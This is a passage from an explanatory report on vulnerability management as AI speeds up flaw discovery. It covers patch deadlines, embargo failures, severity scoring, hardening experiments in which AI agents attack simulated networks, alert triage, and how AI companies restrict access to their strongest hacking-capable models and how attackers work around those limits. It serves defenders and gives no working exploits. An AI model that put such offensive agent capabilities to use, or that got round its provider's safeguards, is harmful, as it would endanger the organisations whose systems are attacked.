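For a flaw in the catalogue, the patch deadline is counted from the day CISA lists it, which can be well after the fix comes out. CISA listed the PHP flaws on 26 October and gave agencies until Thursday the 29th (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). An agency that patched on the last day would have done so eight days after the fix came out. According to a law firm's analysis, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, the guidance doesn't address flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them, or flaws with no fix.

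The directive allows for fixes that come too late: in the most urgent cases, agencies must also check whether an intruder has already got in. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* gives the recommended timetable. An agency should decide within two hours of the listing whether it needs this check. Within a day, it should save evidence that a shutdown would erase and then install the fix, and within three days it should report what it found. The PaperCut intrusion shows why the check matters, since patching the server did not invalidate the credentials the intruder had stolen.

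In the UK, the formal deadline stayed the same while the advice became much stricter. In 2024, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to update internet-facing services within five days and operating systems and applications within a week, according to The Stack's *NCSC vuln management guide details why to update by default*. Qualys' *Key Insights from the NCSC’s Vulnerability Management Guidance* (2024) gives 14 days for internal or air-gapped systems.

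Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security certification, also allows 14 days for serious fixes. Ingeniotech's *Cyber Essentials Vulnerability Management* reports that since 27 April 2026, a company that misses this deadline fails automatically. On 1 December, the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Adkins's *How quickly should you install security updates?* reports that the NCSC now wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours. A company that patches its web server on day 13 can therefore keep its certificate despite being almost two weeks behind the NCSC's advice.

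Other authorities have been less specific. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) describes non-binding practices from the Bank of England and two financial regulators. NCSC NZ advises organisations to patch often, starting with internet-facing systems, but does not specify a number of days.

### Where a slower deadline still works

Attackers use so few flaws that treating every fix as an emergency would waste most of the effort. As of 5 December 2026, 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines* counts 1,814 flaws in the KEV catalogue with a due date, about 0.4% of the number of CVE records in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's database. A deadline of several weeks remains reasonable for a flaw that is outside the catalogue and on a machine that outsiders can't reach.

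The risk is much greater for edge devices, which connect an organisation's network to the internet. NHS England warns that attackers exploit flaws in these devices soon after disclosure. In one recent case, attackers began trying to exploit a Citrix flaw on decoy systems after someone published a proof of concept.

Chaining weakens the case for delaying patches on internal machines, because an intruder who is already inside the network can reach them. Some of the PaperCut victims lost their whole network through two flaws from 2021. But meeting a 60-day deadline would have closed those flaws years before the intruder arrived. The danger on internal systems comes mostly from fixes that nobody ever installs, so the most worrying part of CISA's scheme is the option to wait for the next major upgrade.

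### When a rumour is enough

Researchers usually report a flaw privately, and the developers prepare a fix under embargo before telling the public. In open-source projects, contributors often discuss a proposed fix in public before releasing it. That risk was acceptable when few people could turn such a discussion into an attack within days.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer science professor who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language, had reason to doubt this in August 2026. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) quotes his account. Contributors usually discuss a fix for several days, and he considers it acceptable to release it up to two weeks later. This time, within about ten minutes, his website was receiving requests that tested for the kind of flaw being fixed. He concluded that automated programs were watching public repositories.

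Madhavapeddy is also the programmer whom Schneier quoted, whose agents found the exploit from a rough idea of the flaw.

The requests to the website are weak evidence by themselves. Automated programs probe public websites all day, so the timing might be a coincidence, and a probe doesn't show that anyone broke in. The experiment with agents is more persuasive because Madhavapeddy knew what information they had. But he is an expert on the software, and an outsider might not have known which rumour to follow or how to direct the agents.

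Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, repeated Madhavapeddy's point that discovery at this speed "appears incompatible with existing open source embargo practices" and called for new processes. Schneier cited both remarks in September and concluded that "a mere rumor" is enough for an agent, but he added no further test.

The length of an embargo matters more as flaws become easier to find. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* estimated in 2017 that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of a secret collection of flaws within a year. At that rate, a flaw has a 99% chance of staying secret for nine weeks. If outsiders instead had a hypothetical 5% chance of finding it each week, the chance of it staying secret would be 63% over nine weeks and 90% over two.

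The PHP flaws had an embargo of about that length, planned to run from 19 August to a release on 22 October. Willison quotes an account of how the embargo broke down. News of the flaws leaked without technical details, and the project responded by announcing the coming release early and moving it forward a day. Calif, one of the security companies that reported the flaws, then mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. The company deleted the video, but copies spread and helped others write exploits sooner.

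The embargo had failed by 17 October, when Amazon's decoy recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws. But no earlier attempt is known, so secrecy may have protected PHP users for eight weeks while developers worked on a fix. Publishing the flaws in August would have given attackers the details before a fix was available. The case supports shorter embargoes and more careful handling of advance notices, which alert attackers as well as administrators.

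Madhavapeddy's proposals go in that direction. A reader's summary on Schneier's blog lists three of them:

- **Private development.** Contributors write and discuss the fix out of public view. This gives watchers less to notice, but also means that fewer people review the fix.
- **Continuous shipping.** The project releases each fix as soon as it is ready. Attackers get less time between seeing a fix and its release, and users get more updates to install.
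- **Virtual patching.** A company that carries a website's traffic blocks requests that match the attack until the site's owner installs the fix. It protects only sites that use such a service.

The same summary says that maintainers of small projects lack access to the best models. Madhavapeddy, who was using Claude and DeepSeek V4 Pro, asked for the OCaml team to be included in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders access to restricted models.

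NHS England relied much more heavily on secrecy. In the spring, it ordered staff to make nearly all its public code repositories private by 11 May, citing AI's ability to find flaws. Steelwise's *The NCSC says brace for a patch wave* objects that this doesn't fix the flaws, and that anyone who copied the code earlier still has it. Unit 42 found that models did better with source code, so hiding it might slow some attackers, but it also keeps out researchers who would have reported flaws.

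### More flaws than maintainers can fix

Shorter embargoes require faster fixes, and maintainers are already behind. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws its models have found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

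Some of the remaining reports may be too recent for a fix, and maintainers may have made other fixes that the ledger doesn't record. But users depend on secrecy to protect them from each flaw that is still open, and another model might find the same flaw.

DSHR (2026) describes companies sifting through large numbers of automated or mistaken vulnerability reports. It compares the effect on writing, testing, releasing and installing patches to a denial-of-service attack, which disables a system by overwhelming it with requests.

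System owners then have to test and install the fixes that do come out. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft bundles most Windows fixes into one monthly update, so owners don't have to install 1,400 separate patches. But an update with more changes is harder to test, and owners can't easily reject a single change that breaks something.

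The NCSC had warned of such a surge in May, in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026). According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, expected AI to bring a "forced correction" of problems that software makers had put off for years.

### When the fix does the damage

A rushed fix can break a system, which for some owners is as bad as an attack. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years.

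The Associated Press reports in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI. But the US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. This is one officially acknowledged case of harm from patching, and it does not show how often such harm occurs.

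Whether to test an update before installing it depends on which risk is larger. Suppose the retailer could cut the chance of an outage from 1% to 0.2% by testing the update for five days. If an outage costs £50,000, testing saves £400 on average. If a break-in costs £1 million, the delay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a break-in by less than 0.04 percentage points.

The added risk is probably below that for a randomly chosen flaw, because attackers use only about 1 in 175 flaws anywhere in the world in the first month. It is almost certainly higher for a flaw that attackers are already using against public web servers, and in that case the retailer should install the fix at once or take the server offline.

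### Fixes without the wait

AI can also write patches, but people still have to check them. In *SoK*, a model disagreed with a human reader 15% of the time. If a model were wrong that often when reviewing one patch for each of the 4,866 flaws waiting in Anthropic's ledger, it would misjudge about 730. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre found AI promising for writing patches in its pilot, but warned against overwhelming the people who review and prioritise them.

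Automatic updates remove a different delay, the time between a fix's release and the system owner installing it. According to SQ Magazine, the NCSC recommends them even for embedded devices, along with hot patching, which installs a fix without a restart. deSouza advises owners to have internet-facing systems patch automatically where possible.

Automatic updating also spreads bad updates. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. An attacker who takes over a code library can likewise use its updates to spread malicious code, which is why deSouza sees a conflict between updating immediately and keeping versions known to be safe.

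The NCSC recommends testing during the rollout instead of before it. An organisation with a thousand machines can update ten, watch them for an hour and continue if they work. The retailer has only one web server, so it has to rely on the software's maker to release updates in stages.

In the long run, easier discovery might favour defenders. A post quoted by LWN (2026), a Linux news site, argues that attackers used to gain an advantage by working for months to find a single flaw, and lose it once anyone can find the same flaw easily. Defenders benefit only if someone writes the fix and owners install it. Some owners never will, because old equipment may have no fix or may be too important to switch off. "We all have systems we can't patch," the NCSC's Chichester said in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*.

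## Severity scores, layered defences and detection

System owners who can't install every fix have to decide which to install first, and many go by severity score. They also rely on obstacles to wear attackers out, on alarms to warn them in time to respond, and on AI companies to keep their strongest models away from criminals.

### Ranking flaws one at a time

The standard severity score is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of security response teams, maintains the system. According to its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, software and hardware makers first developed CVSS to meet demand for a uniform rating.

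*Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) lists the factors in the basic severity score: how an attacker reaches the flaw, how complex the attack is, what rights it requires, whether a user has to do something, and how much the attack harms the secrecy, accuracy or availability of data. These facts are the same wherever the software runs, so an expert can score a flaw once for everybody.

For the same reason, the score leaves out anything specific to one network. The flaw in the retailer's web server scores medium whether or not the files it exposes contain a password. The stored password and the account's excess rights have no CVE, so nobody publishes a score for them.

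CVSS lets owners adjust a score for their own circumstances, and FIRST's specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, gives existing security controls and the importance of the affected system as examples. But NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, provides only the basic scores and leaves the adjustment to owners. The retailer might lower the score when it should raise it, because a server that holds only product pages looks unimportant. FIRST, which maintains the standard, is aware of the problem, and its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) has a section on chaining.

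High scores are also too common to be much help. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* reports that a substantial share of flaws score 7 or more. If 80 flaws share the top score and a team has time to examine only 50, it can't use the score to choose which 50. *Ties at the Top* (2026) studies how such ties affect the choice.

One alternative is EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the near future. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) cites a study of about 132,000 flaws that found no clear correlation between CVSS and EPSS. Because EPSS is itself a prediction, the study did not compare CVSS with actual attacks. The study also found that an average of 677 flaws changed their EPSS score each day. Increases were more than three times as likely as decreases, and they were most common among medium-rated flaws. Flaws that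 an owner set aside as medium may therefore be worth rechecking.

EPSS still rates each flaw separately, so it wouldn't link the retailer's three weaknesses either. Both scores remain useful for flaws that do serious harm on their own, and for owners who have no map of their network.

### Breaking the path at its cheapest point

dos Santos argues that severity belongs to paths rather than to single findings, and proposes this score:

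chain severity = CVSS score + 2 + sum of the step weights

A path gets the two extra points if it reaches one of the owner's most valuable systems. Each high-risk step adds 0.6, each medium-risk step adds 0.3 and low-risk steps add nothing. Suppose the retailer's web server flaw has a CVSS score of 5.3 and opens a path to one of those systems through one medium-risk and two high-risk steps. Its chain severity is 5.3 + 2 + 0.3 + 1.2 = 8.8, which is high, just short of critical.

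dos Santos calls the exact numbers a policy choice. They have one odd effect, which is that every additional risky step raises the score, although a longer path is harder to complete.

A path score shows that the web server matters but not where to break the path. To decide that, the retailer has to compare how much work each fix would take. Suppose the security firm finds a second route to the database. An analyst keeps the service account's password on a laptop, which an attacker could take over with a malicious email. The hours below are invented.

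| Fix | Work | Route through the web server | Route through the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the outdated component | 8 hours | Closed | Open |
| Change the password and take it out of the settings file | 30 minutes | Closed | Open |
| Limit the account to sales totals | 2 hours | Closed | Closed |

All three fixes together take ten and a half hours, but limiting the account takes only two and closes both routes, because both depend on its excess rights. If the web server were the only way in, changing the password would take even less time. In general, the owner looks for the set of fixes that takes the least work and removes at least one link from every known path.

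This applies only to known paths, which is a serious limitation. AISI's engineers did not know that a five-step path ran through their cloud platform until a model found it. An intruder could still read files on the retailer's server, and those files might lead to other systems. The retailer should therefore limit the account today and still update the component.

### Obstacles that slow and barriers that block

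Security teams have long added layers of defence in the hope that attackers will give up before getting through them all. This was sensible when each layer took an attacker hours of skilled work. TrustedSec's *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* describes how criminals once rented ready-made kits for attacking browsers. Defenders eventually made these attacks unprofitable by changing the technology, for instance by removing vulnerable browser plug-ins.

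Carlini and colleagues argue that models weaken this kind of defence because they work through tedious steps quickly. In their view, measures that mostly add "friction" may lose much of their value, while "hard barriers" remain important. They report that Mythos Preview wrote exploits in hours that expert testers said would have taken them weeks, though nobody timed the experts. The Cloud Security Alliance is blunter in *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity*, saying that defences which only slow an attacker "crumble" and real barriers still hold.

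The line between the two is less clear than this suggests. Carlini and colleagues' first example of a hard barrier is the random placement of the Linux kernel in memory, but their own model repeatedly got past it by exploiting a second flaw.

A barrier also has to cover the code being attacked. Mythos Preview took over servers running FreeBSD, another operating system, through a 17-year-old flaw. The usual protections should have made the flaw very hard to exploit, but none of them happened to cover that code.

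The table lists some defences the retailer might use and what, if anything, each would stop an attacker with unlimited patience from doing.

| Defence | Against unlimited patience |
|---|---|
| An unadvertised address for the log-in page | Fails, because a scan can find it |
| A limit of ten password guesses an hour | Fails within 42 days if the password is among the 10,000 most common; holds if it is long and random |
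| Multi-factor login, such as two-factor authentication | Holds against a stolen password; fails if the help desk resets the account for the attacker |
| An account that can read only sales totals | Holds unless the attacker finds another account or a flaw in the database |

Attackers can get past multi-factor login by deceiving people. Kutscher reports that voice phishing, in which criminals phone staff or help desks, accounted for 11% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. Service accounts need a different protection, because the programs that use them can't confirm a login on a phone. The retailer could accept the service account's logins only from the machine that runs the sales report.

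### What hardening did to an AI attacker

Most advice on hardening networks lacks measurements of how much it hinders an AI agent, but *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) provides some. In its experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 attacked two simulated networks for an hour at a time while other AI agents defended them.

| Defence | Targets lost, 6-machine network | Targets lost, 30-machine network |
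|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent guarding one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One agent with control of all machines | 0 | 0 |

Guarding a single machine barely helped, because the attacker moved to an identical one next to it. A single defending agent that controlled the whole network cost between $1.31 and $6.41 per test. In the smaller network, it secured every machine within about three minutes, while the attacker took 29 minutes to reach its first target even with no defender.

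The zeros overstate what an owner could achieve. In the larger network, the defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable, which would not work for a business whose customers need access. The attacker also had only an hour.

One result supports segmentation, which means dividing a network so that a machine in one part can't freely reach the others. Even with no defender, the attacker never found the one connection leading to the larger network's databases, so it missed all ten targets there.

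The researchers also used two professional training exercises. In the first, which imitates a technology company, the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines in just over four hours without exploiting any software flaw. It used default and reused passwords and ordinary administration tools, so patching would not have stopped the attack.

A defending agent then got a 30-minute head start and changed every password in the company's Windows network, but left the default passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there, found the new passwords in the recorded commands and took over the network. The attack took 12 hours and captured only six machines. An earlier run without a defender had also ended with six, partly because some machines crashed, so the defender may not have caused the lower count.

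The second exercise had stronger passwords and limits on log-in attempts. Against defenders, the attacker made no progress in runs of about five and seven hours. With no defenders, it took every machine, but only after some 48 hours over several sessions. It finally got through the network with an administrator's password shared by six machines. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute most of the defence's success in the shorter run, in which the defending agent had put its firewall rules on the wrong computer, to the existing passwords and log-in limits. The fairest comparison for that run is an undefended session of similar length, in which the attacker took three machines.

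These results come from single runs, and the researchers' employers sell the agent software, one of the defending models and the training exercises. Opus 4.6 is much less capable than current models. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the much better hardened Zero Energy in every run, though it typically needed 15 hours and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

There is therefore good evidence that hardening delays attackers and means they need more capable models. This helps a lot against criminals who use cheap models, like the PaperCut intruder, who gained full control at only 12 organisations. AISI still recommends the basics of updates, access controls, secure settings and thorough logging. No study has yet measured how much each of these measures, or multi-factor login specifically, helps against an agent.

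### How long an alarm leaves

Security teams have usually counted on having hours or days to deal with an intruder, and many intrusions do last that long. Kutscher reports that the median time between a break-in and its discovery was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days.

Mandiant found that the median time for handing access to a second criminal group was 22 seconds, but Help Net Security reports that Mandiant saw handovers in only 9% of its investigations. Handovers that took 22 seconds or less therefore occurred in under 5% of investigations. Defenders may still have time to respond after a handover, because the second group may not start at once. In one case, about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the group's first hands-on activity.

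The figure makes a minor malware alert more urgent, because a ransomware group's tools may already be on the machine. Kutscher advises teams to treat such alerts as high priority. The figure does not measure how long an attacker takes to get from entry to control.

The PaperCut campaign is better evidence about AI-assisted attacks. Its full takeovers took between 5 and 144 minutes, so a team that needed three hours to respond would have been too late to stop any of them.

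Agents produce plenty of activity that defenders can detect. In the second training exercise, the attack set off 4,157 alerts within 32 minutes. The stronger defending agent then took another 16 minutes to shut the attacker out. That was fast enough in that exercise, but would have been too slow for the fastest PaperCut takeovers. In the first exercise, the same model took about two hours to detect the attacker.

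The noise an attack makes also helps defenders only if they can pick it out from other alerts. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a four-year study of security teams that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% related to real attacks, or about 2 to 13 a day. Even 24,000 alerts, at a minute each, would take 50 people a full eight-hour shift to review.

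Chaining makes alerts harder to sort. Prinos and Brush point out that detection products tend to split an attack into separate alerts for each step. The retailer might get one alert about an unusual file request and another about a log-in from a new address, and dismiss both. Ranking alerts individually misses the attack path for the same reason that ranking flaws individually does.

Defensive software can respond to an attack without waiting for a person. In Prinos and Brush's early trials, Microsoft Defender locked accounts, isolated machines and stopped an automated attack program from stealing credentials or moving through the network. As a result, several runs in a row produced almost no data. However, alerts left over from earlier runs had already put Defender on high alert, which would not be the case when a real intruder first attacked. Prinos and Brush, who work for the company that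 makes the attack program, also cite a test of eleven detection products in which most products neither blocked nor logged the majority of attacks.

Automatic responses can also target legitimate activity. Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *ARENA*, tested two simple rule-based defenders on a simulated ransomware attack. Both caught all five malicious steps but also flagged three legitimate actions that looked similar. When those legitimate actions happened four times as often, only 5 of 17 alarms were correct. After the log format changed, one defender still detected every step but could no longer identify the program responsible for two of them. A language model might cope better, but a network's owner can't assume that a defender that worked in one network will work in another.

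The safest automatic responses are narrow ones agreed in advance. If the retailer's service account logs in from an unfamiliar address, the system can disable it at once, and a false alarm would only delay one sales report. Shutting down the web server on every alarm would be far more disruptive. People still have to practise making the larger decisions. Witts (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* that Paul Chichester of the NCSC calls such exercises the most useful step an organisation can take.

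### Safeguards on the leading models

AI companies try to stop criminals from using their models to hack by refusing requests, monitoring accounts and limiting access. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected defenders. Security teams can now apply for one of three tiers of access to Anthropic's models, according to Anthropic (2026). These controls stop some attackers, and Anthropic caught the 2025 espionage campaign through this kind of account monitoring.

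They work less well once similar skills are available elsewhere. A month after the Mythos announcement, Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, had done comparably well in AISI's tests, and that the company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models.

The Aisle result is weaker than it sounds. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that the study didn't show that a cheap model could search a large program unaided and find the same flaws. Aisle's researchers also accept that building working exploits may take a model as strong as Mythos.

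SANS, a security training organisation, argues that earlier models could already chain exploits if someone built enough software around them, and that Mythos mainly reduced the engineering required. If so, restricting the best models does little against skilled groups but may still hold back the many criminals who can't do that engineering. This protection is temporary, because open-weight models have trailed the leading ones by only 4 to 7 months. Restrictions also do nothing against attackers like the PaperCut intruder, for whom a DeepSeek model was enough.

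Restricting access to models also hurts defenders. A directive issued on national security grounds limited access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models for less than three weeks in 2026, and 76 security leaders signed an open letter against it. SANS agreed with them that the limits probably hurt defenders more than attackers, since sophisticated attackers had already combined several models into capable systems. This judgement comes from people who had lost access to a tool they used, and nobody has measured the effect on attackers or defenders.

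### Who gets to search first

Defenders already know their own systems, which an attacker has to discover. Aikido's *Anthropic Mythos cybersecurity risks overblown* argues that this knowledge matters more than the strength of the model, because an agent that can see the code and the running system needs fewer attempts. Aikido sells security tools, but independent tests suggest the same. In Jiang and colleagues' ranges, every model succeeded at least three times as often when it was given the layout, the weaknesses and the necessary passwords. A system's owner can give its own agent most of that information on the first day.

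Software makers have already used this advantage. Firefox's April release contained 271 fixes for flaws that Mythos Preview had found, more than 20 times the monthly average, according to Anthropic's *Defend at the pace threats now demand*. Some of the flaws had survived decades of human review.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, cite researchers who expect attackers to benefit more than defenders. Agents make it worthwhile to attack obscure systems that criminals used to ignore, and the owners of these systems are often the least likely to check them for vulnerabilities. Direct contests haven't settled which side benefits more. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a contest in which AI agents attacked and defended at the same time, with no statistically significant difference between the two sides.

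Searching for vulnerabilities also creates work for the people who check the results. Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, found Mythos Preview's reports clearer and quicker to judge than other models'. But Cloudflare deliberately sets its search system to report too much rather than too little, so its staff still have to dismiss many false leads.

Early access has mostly gone to the makers of widely used software. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) calls this sensible but notes that industrial controls, medical devices and regional banks' software are different. Models are probably worse at finding flaws in such unusual systems, but an attacker who knows the field could compensate for that.

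Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run, though attackers may be ahead at first. They compare models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but developers now routinely use them to find flaws before release.

The argument that AI models help defenders is strongest for misconfigurations and excessive permissions, because the owner can fix these without waiting for anyone else, as AISI did on its cloud platform. The retailer could give an agent its settings files and account list, and restrict the service account the same day.
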